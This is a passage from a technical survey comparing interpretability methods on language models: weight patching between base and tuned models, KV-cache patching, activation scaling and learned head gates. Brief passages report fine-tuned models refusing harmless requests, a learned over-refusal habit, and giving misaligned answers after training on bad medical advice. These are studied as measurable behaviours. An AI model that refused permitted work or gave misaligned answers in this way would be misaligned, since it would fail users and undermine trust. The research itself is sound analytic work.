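| 2 → 5 | 1 → 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 → 2 | 1 → 3 | +6 | 0 | −4 |

The component with the unchanged weight only relays a change made earlier, so activation patching detects it and weight patching doesn't. The component in the last row is more troublesome because training tripled its weight, but copying that weight into the base model has no effect, since the base model gives the component no input. The new weight matters only if another part changes too, as with the inputs to an AND gate. Copying the base weight into the tuned model does detect the component, so weight patching, like activation patching, is more informative when done in both directions.

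*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) weight-patched a single head from a mature checkpoint into an earlier checkpoint of the same training run, where the model's logit difference was negative. The patch copied the head's query, key, value and output matrices, along with its own biases. This closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap in logit difference in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The patched head computed its output from the early checkpoint's activations, so the inputs it needed were already present at that stage of training.

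### Scoring copies of instruction-tuned weights

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the method to look for the parameters that make a tuned model follow instructions. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They took six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters or without commas.

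An open-ended answer has no single correct token, so the logit difference is of little use here. Sun and colleagues scored an internal direction instead. They ran the tuned model on prompts with the instruction ($x^{+}$) and without it ($x^{-}$), and averaged the difference in the residual stream $z$ at one layer and token position:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[z_t(x_i^{+}) - z_t(x_i^{-})\right]$$

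To choose the layer, they added each layer's $v$ to the base model's residual stream and kept the layer where this best restored the behaviour. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this was layer 17 of 28. The score $F(M, x)$ is the similarity between $v$ and model $M$'s residual stream at that layer.

The next step is to copy one component's parameters from the tuned model into the base model. For an MLP neuron, these are its gate, up and down weights. For a head, they are only the query and output matrices, because several heads may share the key and value matrices. The restoration score has the same form as recovery:

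$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_b^{c \leftarrow t}, x) - F(M_b, x)}{F(M_t, x) - F(M_b, x)}\right]$$

Here $M_b^{c \leftarrow t}$ is the base model with the tuned parameters in component $c$. Sun and colleagues also copied activations between the models, using the same prompts and score.

The 3-billion model has 229,376 neurons, and testing them all by copying took about 25 hours. For the 13-billion model it took 20 days. They therefore used a gradient estimate, the parameter version of attribution patching, which replaces the numerator with

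$$\sum_{p \in c}\left(\theta_{t,p} - \theta_{b,p}\right)\frac{\partial F(M_b, x)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

The estimate took 6 and 28 seconds. Its errors arise partly because a neuron's weights multiply one another, while the estimate adds their separate effects. If training raised the gate's output, the up value and the down weight by 10% each, the neuron's contribution would rise by 33%, but the estimate would give 30%. If training doubled all three, the contribution would rise by 700%, but the estimate would give 300%.

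The estimate and the exact method shared 80% of their top 1,000 neurons in the 3-billion-parameter model but only 49% in the 13-billion-parameter model. For the top 20 heads, the overlap was 66% to 68% in all three models. The main text describes the estimate as a filter applied before exact tests, but according to the supplement, neurons were ranked directly by the estimate and exact copying was used mostly for heads. The evidence about individual neurons is therefore weaker than readers would infer from the exact formula, especially in the larger models.

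### Middle-layer heads and early neurons

On the capital-letters task, activation patching gave the highest scores to heads in the middle layers and neurons near them. Weight patching scored neurons in the early layers highest, and the two methods' top-scoring components overlapped little. The 8- and 13-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons are the likely source of the instruction signal, and that middle-layer heads gather it and pass it on.

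Some of this difference follows from how the methods work. If tuning left the embeddings unchanged, components in the first layer receive the same inputs in both models, so copying all their parameters has the same effect as copying their activations. In later layers, the inputs differ because changes from earlier layers accumulate, and only activation patching includes the effects of those differences. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also ranks heads by copying their outputs from tuned models into a base model, so its top heads may score highly because of changes in earlier layers.

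Weight patching doesn't treat heads and neurons quite equally. It replaces all of a neuron's weights, but for a head it leaves the base model's key and value weights in place. If tuning mainly changed what a head copies, by changing its value matrix, the head would look unimportant.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the early neurons supply input to the middle-layer heads. For each of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest, they computed which change in the head's input would most increase the score, then ranked earlier neurons by how far their weight changes pushed the input in that direction. In the 3-billion model, the 200 neurons traced from each head overlapped with the neurons found by weight patching by 35.3% on average, with averages of 50.7% for capital letters and 24.6% for avoiding commas. Two random sets of 200 neurons would overlap by about 0.1%.

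However, random sets are too easy a comparison, because the two rankings would overlap somewhat whichever heads we started from. Both multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same score, and the traced ranking follows those gradients through the input of a chosen head. Tracing from randomly chosen heads at similar depths would show how much of the 0.353 is specific to the top 20.

Ablation and restoration give more direct evidence. On the capital-letters task, ablating a few of the top patched heads before layer 17 sharply reduced the tuned model's performance, but restoring those heads in the base model helped little. Ablating the early neurons found by weight patching reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more of it. After layer 17, ablating or restoring neurons again had large effects, while restoring heads did little. Sun and colleagues interpret these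 later neurons as turning the instruction signal into output.

Restoration here means copying tuned weights into the base model, whichever method chose the components. A head that only relays a signal has nothing new in its weights, so copying them can't restore the behaviour. The result supports the view that the important changes aren't in those heads' query and output matrices. Testing whether their signal is enough to produce the behaviour would require copying all of their activations together.

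The neurons also seem to depend on one another. Ablating a fairly small set of early neurons caused an abrupt collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. A score for one copied neuron could therefore greatly understate what it does as part of the group.

### Other differences between the models

Instruction tuning changes more than the six behaviours in the study. A copied neuron could raise the score by making the base model treat the prompt as a chat, even if the neuron has nothing to do with capital letters. Subtracting prompts without the instruction makes $v$ more specific but doesn't do the same for the effect of copied weights. A better check is to restore the neurons found for one task and test the model on all six. Recovery was usually strongest on the original task, with smaller effects on the others, so the neurons are partly specialised.

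Copied weights may also work poorly among untuned layers, because tuning adjusted all the components together. The resulting activations may be off-distribution even though both sets of weights come from working models. A low score could then reflect the mismatch between the copied weights and the rest of the model.

The score is based on the tuned model, so a component scores well if it makes the base model resemble the tuned one internally, even though the base model might be able to follow the instruction in some other way. The check that used the difference between output distributions has the same problem, because it also takes the tuned model as its standard. Accuracy on IFEval avoids this problem. Copying the parameters of the top 5% of heads and neurons recovered a substantial part of the tuned models' accuracy, and the components selected by weight patching did better than those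 selected by activation patching. These results cover only the six IFEval tasks for which the researchers found a reliable direction. The directions for the other tasks were too weak to use.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Weight patching shows which component's new parameters matter, but not at which tokens. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) can copy different components at different token positions. The paper uses this method instead of copying the residual stream between models because an early copy at the last token may overwrite information that helps determine what later heads retrieve.

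Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, separated processing the prompt from generating the answer. They fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks and copied the stored keys and values between each tuned model and its original. When the tuned model's keys and values for the prompt are copied into the original model, the original weights generate the answer to a prompt that the tuned weights processed.

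Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly transferred to the original model this way, and mostly disappeared when the tuned model received the original's stored values. Skills such as extracting structured records mostly did not transfer. Harmful tendencies learned from bad medical advice transferred substantially. The original Qwen2.5-7B never gave misaligned answers by itself, but gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the tuned model's stored values for every token. The tuned model gave them 7.2% of the time.

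Loos and Eberle describe the first kind of behaviour as being in the cache and the second as being in the weights. But the tuned weights produced the cache, so both kinds come from changes that training made to the weights. The experiment shows when the tuned weights are needed. For the habits, using them only to process the prompt is often enough, and most of the effect comes from a few positions, especially those of tokens that were the same in every training example.

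On one parsing task, 17% to 41% of answers degenerated into repetition when the tuned model used the original's cached values throughout. The split between habits and skills may depend on the type of training. These models had light fine-tuning, which added small trainable matrices to the original weights. With a higher learning rate or full fine-tuning, the tuned models seemed to rely less on the cache.

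### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues assumed that if restoring an activation at some layer recovers a fact, that layer is a good place to edit the weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this by using regression to predict edit success. Across several editing methods and problems, adding the causal tracing effect to a regression that already included the edited layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. Editing five layers, to match the number that causal tracing restores, did not strengthen the relationship between the tracing effect and edit success.

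The relationship was strongest when the editing problem used the same noisy subject as causal tracing, but even then tracing explained only an additional 3%. So causal tracing might correctly identify where the model uses a fact and still give almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. An edit needs only some route from the changed weights to the output, such as the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described.

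In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted alignment training to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one case, edits at random locations worked as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

Weight patching is less exposed to this objection. An optimised edit can use any values that produce the desired output, but weight patching can only use values that training produced. Most such copies could easily fail, so success is stronger evidence. It still doesn't identify the best place for a new edit, since training may have used one of many workable locations.

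Sun and colleagues also tested their weight-patching scores in practice by merging expert models, giving each expert more influence over the components where its score was higher. A model merged this way from code and instruction experts scored 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 40.3% for a plain average of the two. The instruction expert alone scored 35.5%, so preserving its important components can't fully explain the merged model's result.

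### Where a capability is used and where training wrote it

Activation patching between prompts can show that a component's output carries a distinction the model uses. It can't tell us when the component acquired that role, because it never compares two sets of weights. Weight scaling in the tuned model measures how much the model relies on the component, but the weights it multiplies combine everything the component learned in pretraining with everything it learned in tuning. To vary only the part that tuning added, we can use

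$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_b + \lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_b)$$

In the tuned model, $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing and $\lambda = 0$ restores the base weights. A large effect at $\lambda = 0$ means that the tuned model's behavior depends on the changes tuning made to those weights. Copying the tuned weights into the base model tests whether those changes are enough to produce the behavior without the rest of the tuning. Comparing checkpoints, as *Copying Before Suppression* does, limits the test to changes made during a particular stretch of training.

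*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies "caving", in which a model gives in to a biasing cue in the prompt. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output at the answer position with its output on a prompt without the cue. In the most effective layer, this removed 51% of caving in base models and 54% in tuned ones, averaged over five model pairs. They also copied the base model's query and output matrices into the relevant heads of a tuned Llama model, or copied a whole attention layer, but the tuned model's rate of caving barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.81 or 0.82. The simplest explanation is that pretraining had already built these heads before tuning, though other components could have compensated for the copy.

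However, copying the tuned MLPs from the first two layers into the base Llama model raised its caving on chat-format prompts from 0.21 to 0.57. It also raised the model's accuracy without any cue from 0.03 to 0.22, so these early weights probably help the model handle the chat format in general.

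## How results have been compared across studies

Researchers who use both patching and ablation often patch first to choose components, then ablate the ones they chose. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses patching to find attention heads that shift a model towards the behaviour it shows when it reasons step by step, then zeroes those heads while the model completes a bare equation, answers directly, or writes out its reasoning. This design can reveal heads that patching overrated, but not heads that it missed, because only the selected heads are ablated. To measure how well the two methods agree, researchers have to apply both to every component, or to components chosen without regard to either score.

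### Both methods on the same heads

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, applied both methods to every head that moves information between columns in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the label of a new row. Each of its 18 layers has three such heads. In one task, the label was $a \cdot b + c$, computed from three columns. For patching, the researchers shifted some input values and restored one head's clean output. For ablation, they removed one head's contribution, although the paper doesn't state whether they replaced it with zero or with a mean. For each head number, the table gives the largest effect, in standard deviations, and the layer where it occurred.

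| Head number | Patching | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 (layer 13) | 0.015 (layer 13) |
| 1 | 0.196 (layer 12) | 0.016 (layer 12) |
| 2 | 0.228 (layer 6) | 0.076 (layer 0) |

Each layer of a standard transformer has its own heads with their own weights, and the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping the numbers of two heads in layer 6, along with their weights, would not change the model's function. The table therefore summarises 54 separate heads rather than three, and head 2 of layer 0 has no special connection with head 2 of layer 6. Gupta and colleagues treat head 2 as if it were one head across layers when they conclude that it is most necessary at layer 0 and most restorable at layer 6.

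On this reading, the two methods still disagree. Ablation singles out one head in the first layer, while patching gives its highest scores to heads in layers 6 and 13. A first-layer head that adds about the same vector to every row would produce this pattern, since it would have a high level and a low contrast. The paper doesn't report the measurements needed to check this explanation. The larger numbers in the patching column mean little, because they depend on how far the researchers shifted the inputs.

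On a second task, where the label was the square of the sum of 50 columns, head 2 of layer 16 had the largest ablation effect. Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute the shift from layer 0 to layer 16 to the task's complexity, but the effects in the two layers were close, at 0.066 and 0.074 respectively. Patching also sometimes moved the prediction away from its clean value. Restoring the clean output of head 1 in layer 17 did so by 25.5% of the gap. This head also had the largest ablation effect among the heads numbered 1, so the two methods would appear to agree on it if signs were ignored.

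In the study, replacing the whole residual stream with its clean values restored about 100% of the prediction at every layer. This patch has to restore the clean output in any model of this type, because everything after the patched layer depends only on the stream. The result therefore doesn't support the paper's interpretation that information is highly distributed.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, designed a fairer comparison. Their prompts contain 50 copies of the symbol B and 150 of C, or the reverse, followed by 50 copies of A. They measured the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful" in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Neither word is correct. The quantity of interest is $\Delta$, the difference in this score between the two kinds of prompt. They then zeroed a set of heads at the last token, or replaced the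 heads' outputs with their averages from the opposite kind of prompt, and computed

$$\text{shrink} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|} \qquad\qquad \text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ is the difference that remains when the heads are set to zero on both kinds of prompt, and $\Gamma$ is how far the patch moves the score towards the opposite prompt's score. Suppose $\Delta$ is 2. If zeroing leaves a difference of 0.5, shrink is 0.75. If patching moves the score by 1.5, match is also 0.75. A patch that moves the score by 2.5 has a recovery of 1.25, but its match is 0.75 because match falls when a patch overshoots.

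Ablation measures a contrast here, as patching does, because the heads are zero on both kinds of prompt, so shrink and match would be equal in an additive network. Li and colleagues prove that the gap between the two scores can't exceed a limit set by the non-additive part of the network's response. Any gap therefore reflects interactions in the network, not the distinction between contrast and level.

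The paper selects a separate set of up to 12 heads for each of four symbol arrangements, using a search that rewards shrink and match equally. The table compares these sets with sets of the same size chosen by the paper's "sensitivity-only" rule.

| Arrangement | Heads | Balanced search: shrink, match | Sensitivity-only: shrink, match |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 1 | 0.906, 0.974 | 0.920, 0.960 |
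| C first | 12 | 0.655, 0.759 | 0.704, 0.648 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916, 0.914 | 0.934, 0.831 |
| Random order | about 7 | 0.866, 0.823 | 0.895, 0.716 |

With the balanced search, the two scores differ by at most 0.10, partly because the search looks for heads that do well on both. With the other rule, they differ by up to 0.18. Random sets from the same layers had an average shrink of 0.02 to 0.07. So for these heads, removal and replacement give broadly similar results once both measure a contrast. However, Li and colleagues edited only the last token and chose heads partly for their ablation scores, and both choices make agreement more likely. Khemais's similar check on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was less encouraging, with errors of up to 0.25 on four prompt pairs and complete failure on a fifth.

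They also ranked heads by patching them one at a time and tested the highest-ranked ones as a set. This set had a lower sum of shrink and match than the balanced search in all four arrangements, for example 1.520 against 1.689 for random order. The balanced search also had the advantage of testing heads together, so this doesn't show that patching is the worse guide.

Guo and colleagues also scored each of the 24 blocks of GPT-2 small both ways, but they compared patching with zeroing in a single run and so combined contrast with level. Khemais distinguishes their experiment from his own work because they zeroed activations and he edited weights. The more important difference is that they edited only the last token, whereas a weight edit affects every token.

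### Learned scaling factors

An experimenter who scales components has to choose $\lambda$. Some researchers let an optimiser choose it. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, learned a separate number $\alpha$ for each layer, token position and type of activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h\,(1 + \beta\alpha)$$

With $\beta = 1$ the edited model should favour the correct answer, and with $\beta = -1$ the wrong one. The training objective also penalises changes to the probabilities of other tokens and pushes most of the $\alpha$ values towards zero. On prompts such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:", the factors determine whether the model favours "Berlin" or "Paris".

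Stoehr and colleagues compared scaling activations with adding learned vectors at the same places. For a 19-token prompt and one type of activation in GPT-2 XL, scaling needs 912 numbers and adding vectors needs 1,459,200. In GPT-2 small, the two methods changed answers about equally well for a given amount of disturbance to other tokens. Scaling accounted for about 85% of the best trade-offs between changing the answer and editing few places.

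The learned factors succeed by treating tokens differently. In one example where the right answer is "Tom", they strengthen activations at "Tom" around layers 15 to 20 and weaken those at "Anne". Multiplying a vector for "Mary" can't in general turn it into one for "John", but here both names are already in the prompt, so changing their relative strength is enough. Multiplying a weight matrix applies one factor at every token and can't do this, so the result is little evidence of how well weight scaling would steer the answer.

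Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) used a method closer to weight scaling in *Causal Head Gating*. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 at every position, just before the output matrix $W_O$. This is equivalent to scaling the head's share of $W_O$ by the same number. They kept the model's weights fixed and fitted the gates to raise the probability of the correct text.

A gate may end near 1 because the head is important, or because the head has no effect on the task and so nothing pushed the gate down. Nam and colleagues distinguished these cases by continuing the fit twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. They call the head facilitating if the gate stays high under both, interfering if it stays low under both, and irrelevant if it follows the pressure.

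To check these labels, they switched heads fully on or off in order of their scores. The probability of the correct text fell when they ablated facilitating heads, barely changed for irrelevant heads, and rose for interfering heads until none were left. The check is fairly easy to pass, because the optimiser had fitted the gates to raise the same probability by scaling the same outputs. It does confirm that extreme gate values predict the effect of full removal, which was uncertain because dose responses in other experiments were curved.

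The comparison with patching provides more independent evidence. Nam and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on six tasks, such as finding antonyms. They shuffled the answers in the worked examples, restored each head's clean output in turn, and marked the heads whose effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean. These heads had higher facilitation scores on average than the rest (t = 8.52). Heads that patching had identified on the ABA and ABB pattern tasks also had higher scores on average (t = 11.18).

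Those tests show an association but don't measure its strength for individual heads. They don't give a rank correlation, or the share of highly gated heads that patching also found. Nam and colleagues expected gating to find many heads that patching misses, so they didn't count such heads as disagreements. They also used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 separate fits, and the fits varied widely. The next table gives the percentage of heads in the same model with a facilitation score of at least 0.5, over ten fits on three other tasks.

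| Task | In every fit | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7 | 72.8 |
| Common sense | 3.0 | 68.2 |
| Mathematics | 18.3 | 74.4 |

If the six tasks resemble these, about seven in ten randomly chosen heads would also reach 0.5 at least once. A high maximum is therefore weak evidence about any single head, even though the group averages clearly differ.

Redundancy explains why the fits vary. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer, as in an OR circuit. Restoring them one at a time gives both a high score, while zeroing them one at a time gives both a score of zero. Under pressure to close gates, the optimiser keeps one head and drops the other, and a different random seed may lead it to keep the other head instead. All three results are correct for the same circuit. A learned gate measures how useful a head is once the optimiser has also changed the other heads.

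Nam and colleagues also trained gates to preserve performance on a task in one prompt format and destroy it in another. For example, they preserved it when the prompt gave ten examples and destroyed it when the prompt gave an instruction. This adds a contrast between prompt formats to scaling, since closing the gate of a head that both formats need equally would damage the format the gates are supposed to preserve. Gates trained on five tasks also worked on a sixth, forming plurals, where accuracy fell only from 98% to 92% with examples but from 98% to 0% with the instruction. When the gates were instead trained to preserve the instruction format and destroy the example format, accuracy with the instruction still fell to 21%.

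### Swapping attention and scaling it

*Many Biases, One Circuit* reports results from both activation patching and scaling attention weights. In three models, patching eight heads with their outputs from a prompt without the biasing cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Gemma-2-2b, multiplying all attention to the cue by 0.1 removed 75% of the increase in caving caused by the cue.

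The percentages measure different things. The patching figure is based only on questions that the model answered correctly without the cue and wrongly with it. The scaling figure is based on the share of all cued prompts on which the model chose the cued option. The interventions also differ, since the patch changes eight heads at the last token, while scaling changes every head in every layer wherever a token attends to the cue. Even the two models with the closest results could therefore respond differently to the same edit.

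Scaling also removed 76% of the accuracy the model gained when the cue pointed to the right answer. Patching from a prompt without the cue should have a similar drawback, because the donor prompt contains neither a correct nor an incorrect cue.

Another experiment in the paper matches the conditions much better. Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B each have checkpoints from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The later checkpoint is more susceptible, meaning that a cue raises the probability of the cued option more. In six middle layers only, the researchers replaced each checkpoint's attention patterns with those the other produced on the same prompt. For cues that suggest an answer, this moved susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's value. They then multiplied attention to the cue by a constant in the same layers, which moved susceptibility 75% to 99% of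 the way.

Both tests use the same layers, outcome and normalisation, so the results are good evidence that copying and scaling can agree about where a difference lies. The higher figures for scaling don't mean it is the more accurate method. Copying replaces the whole attention pattern and has no adjustable setting, whereas the researchers chose the scaling factor so that certain later heads would attend to the cued letter as often as they do in the other checkpoint. A different target would have given a different factor.

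The paper also reports scaling other sets of layers as controls, but this closed at most 43% of the gap in the later heads' attention. It rightly does not treat these controls as a fair comparison, because a weak effect on behaviour could result from a weak edit.

### What agreement should be compared with

If two methods each name their five most important heads in GPT-2 small, how many should the lists share by chance? Each head in one list has a 5 in 144 chance of appearing in the other, so the expected number is

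$$\frac{k^2}{N} = \frac{5 \times 5}{144} \approx 0.17$$

Huang's faulty and corrected ablation code produced top-five lists with no heads in common. Two random lists of five from the 144 heads would have no overlap 84% of the time, and would share two or more heads about 1% of the time. Fairly similar rankings that differ only near the top would also usually have no overlap. The near-zero correlation across all 144 heads is much stronger evidence that the two versions measured different things.

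Longer lists share more heads by chance. Two random lists of 26 heads, the size of the published John and Mary circuit, share 4.7 on average. Many papers report the Jaccard index instead of the raw count. This index divides the number of shared components by the number that appear in either list. If two lists of seven share five heads, the index is 5/9, or 0.56. Readers who mistake the index for the fraction of each list that is shared will underestimate the agreement, which is 5/7, or 71%.

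Overlap can also understate how similarly two sets behave. Li and colleagues selected heads using "various" and "successful" as the answer tokens, then selected heads again using other pairs of tokens. They tested both the original and the new heads on each new pair.

| New answer tokens | Shrink, new heads | Shrink, old heads | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no | 0.812 | 0.772 | 0.610 |
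| A, B | 0.861 | 0.704 | 0.390 |
| cat, dog | 0.642 | 0.382 | 0.240 |

For "A" and "B" the index is only 0.39, yet the old heads had about 82% of the new heads' effect. Some of the heads that differ are probably interchangeable or contribute little.

Rank correlation uses every component, so it can hide agreement about the few that matter. If two methods put the same ten heads of GPT-2 small first, in the same order, but rank the other 134 independently at random, the expected rank correlation is only 0.19. Conversely, if their rankings are identical except that one method puts heads 6 to 10 ahead of heads 1 to 5, the correlation is above 0.999, but the top-five lists share no heads. Reporting the correlation together with the overlap at several list lengths gives a much better picture than either alone.

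Correlations between two unrelated sets of 144 scores centre on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. That baseline is too lenient for attention heads, because depth affects most measures. If two methods both give large scores to late layers, their rankings will correlate even if they rank the heads within each layer completely differently. Shuffling the scores within each layer many times, and recomputing the correlation each time, gives a baseline that includes this shared effect of depth.

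Noise in each method also limits how well two rankings can agree. If each method is repeated on new prompts, its new scores will correlate with its earlier ones at some value, $r_1$ for the first method and $r_2$ for the second. Even if both methods measured the same property, their scores would correlate with each other at only about $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. With values of 0.9 and 0.6, this limit is 0.73, so a measured correlation of 0.7 would mean the methods agree almost as well as their noise allows. This check is especially important for learned gates, which vary a lot between fits.

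A correlation also has to compare the same components. Nam and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.949 between the head scores of different Llama models, to support their claim that the distribution of roles is similar. Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters have different numbers of heads, so these correlations can't be between matching heads and are presumably between distributions of scores. Sorting two lists of scores before correlating them usually gives a high correlation, even if the scores are unrelated.

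Studies also use the same name for different measures. Recovery usually compares two prompts, but *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines a recovery fraction as the share of the damage from an ablation that disappears when the experimenter restores clean activations from the same prompt. A value of 1 means that the restoration undid all the damage, but the restored activations might still not carry the answer over to another prompt, which the paper tests separately by patching between prompts.

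"Faithfulness" is just as ambiguous. In research on circuits, it usually means how much of a behaviour remains when the experimenter keeps a chosen set of components and replaces everything else. Stoehr and colleagues use it to mean that an edit leaves the probabilities of unrelated tokens unchanged. A set of heads could easily score well in one sense and badly in the other.

Circuit faithfulness also depends on how the experimenter replaces the rest of the network. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders on this point. The circuit in *Through the Looking Glass*, for example, preserved far more predictions when the rest of the network was replaced with zeros than when it was replaced with values from other inputs.

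### Matching two experiments

A patching score and a scaling score are comparable only if both interventions affect the same part of the component. Li and colleagues patched the queries and keys, which set a head's attention, separately from what the head writes. For representative heads in three of the four arrangements, patching the queries and keys gave a match of 0.12 to 0.35, while patching what the head writes gave 0.85 to 0.92. In the fourth arrangement, with C first, the figures were 0.72 and 0.61. Patching the whole output and scaling $W_Q$ could therefore give very different scores for the same head without implying different conclusions about its importance.

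Comparisons also need to account for which token positions were edited. When Li and colleagues edited their chosen heads only at the positions of the symbols, shrink was at most 0.059 and match was essentially zero. Nearly all of these heads' measured effect came from the last token. For heads like these, scaling $W_O$ at every position would probably give about the same result as scaling the output at the last token, but the results would differ for a head that detects repeated names in the middle of a prompt.

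The choice of replacement value moderately affects results, even among reasonable options. In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues repeated their tests with eight ways of replacing the heads' outputs. The lowest shrink was 0.81 with B first, 0.52 with C first, and 0.71 in random order. A figure from only one replacement rule can therefore look more exact than it is.

The size of the edit is harder to match because patching and scaling express it in different units. One solution is to compare the lengths of the changes. A patch changes a head's output by $h^{\text{don}} - h^{\text{rec}}$, and scaling changes it by $(\lambda - 1)h^{\text{rec}}$, so the two changes have equal length when

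$$|\lambda - 1| = \frac{\lVert h^{\text{don}} - h^{\text{rec}} \rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{rec}} \rVert}$$

If the receiver output has length 10 and the donor output differs from it by a vector of length 4, $\lambda$ should be 0.6 or 1.4 to match the size of the patch. Zeroing the head makes a change of length 10, two and a half times as large as the patch, so comparing patching with zeroing would confound the direction of the change with its size. Because the ratio of the two lengths varies between prompts, a single weight edit can match the patches only on average.

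*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) shows that the nominal size of an intervention can be misleading. Any weight matrix is a sum of parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, scaled by a strength called a singular value. Shihab and colleagues deleted the strongest 1% of these parts from selected layers of several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting them from the query and key matrices lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 25.1 percentage points, while a comparable random edit lowered it by 2.6.

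The strongest 1% of directions hold far more than 1% of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values), so the researchers also removed random directions with the same total energy. This did much less damage. In another control, they restored the matrix's original size by multiplying the remaining singular values, typically by 1.24. Accuracy still fell by 25.9 points, so the loss of overall size wasn't the main cause of the damage.

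Shihab and colleagues found that the same edit lowered accuracy by 17.2 points when they applied it to MLPs and by 14.7 when they applied it to the value and output matrices. Both drops were smaller than the one for queries and keys, but they say their data don't show that queries and keys matter most for mathematics. Removing 1% of directions removes a different amount of energy from each type of matrix. On another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, the MLP edit did more damage than the query and key edit.

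The paper applies activation patching and causal tracing to the same kind of problem. Reaching 95% of the maximum recovery required at least 3.2% of activation sites under patching and 5.1% under tracing. The paper rejects using these figures and the weight edit's 1% to conclude that the weight edit is the most selective method, because the percentages count different units. The weight edit changes 1% of a matrix's directions, which act on every token of every problem, while a patched site belongs to one run, so the percentages don't measure how much of the network's computation each method changed.

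The result of the same edit can depend on the outcome measure. Li and colleagues zeroed eight heads chosen using only the symbol prompts and tested the model on ordinary English questions about which of two statements had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for eight heads chosen on English prompts and 0.8 for random heads. Measured by shrink, the figures were 0.428, 0.734 and 0.059. The order is the same, but a reader given only 8.2 points for the first edit and 0.734 for the second couldn't tell which had the smaller effect.

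Dividing a patch's effect by the gap between the two prompts' outputs puts results on a common scale only when the gap is reasonably large. Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of corrupting the 50-column table. Shifting ten columns changed the average prediction by 1.81. Replacing 25 columns with noise changed it by only about 0.05, because increases and decreases cancelled. A patch that moved the average prediction by 0.01 would have a recovery of 0.6% with the first corruption and 20% with the second. The high percentages under the noise corruption changed from one random seed to another, and the researchers discarded them.

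None of the studies compared here multiplies one component's stored weights by a range of factors and also patches that component on the same prompts with the same measure. Nam and colleagues use factors that are equivalent to weight scaling, but they fit the factors for all the heads together. Li and colleagues match the prompts, positions and measure, but they scale only to zero and only at the last token. Khemais edits stored weights, but he removes selected directions instead of multiplying the whole matrix. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult in GPT-2 small. With 144 heads, five values of $\lambda$ and 100 pairs of prompts, scaling each head's share of $W_O$ on both prompts would take 144,000 forward passes, and patching each head in both directions would take another 28,800.
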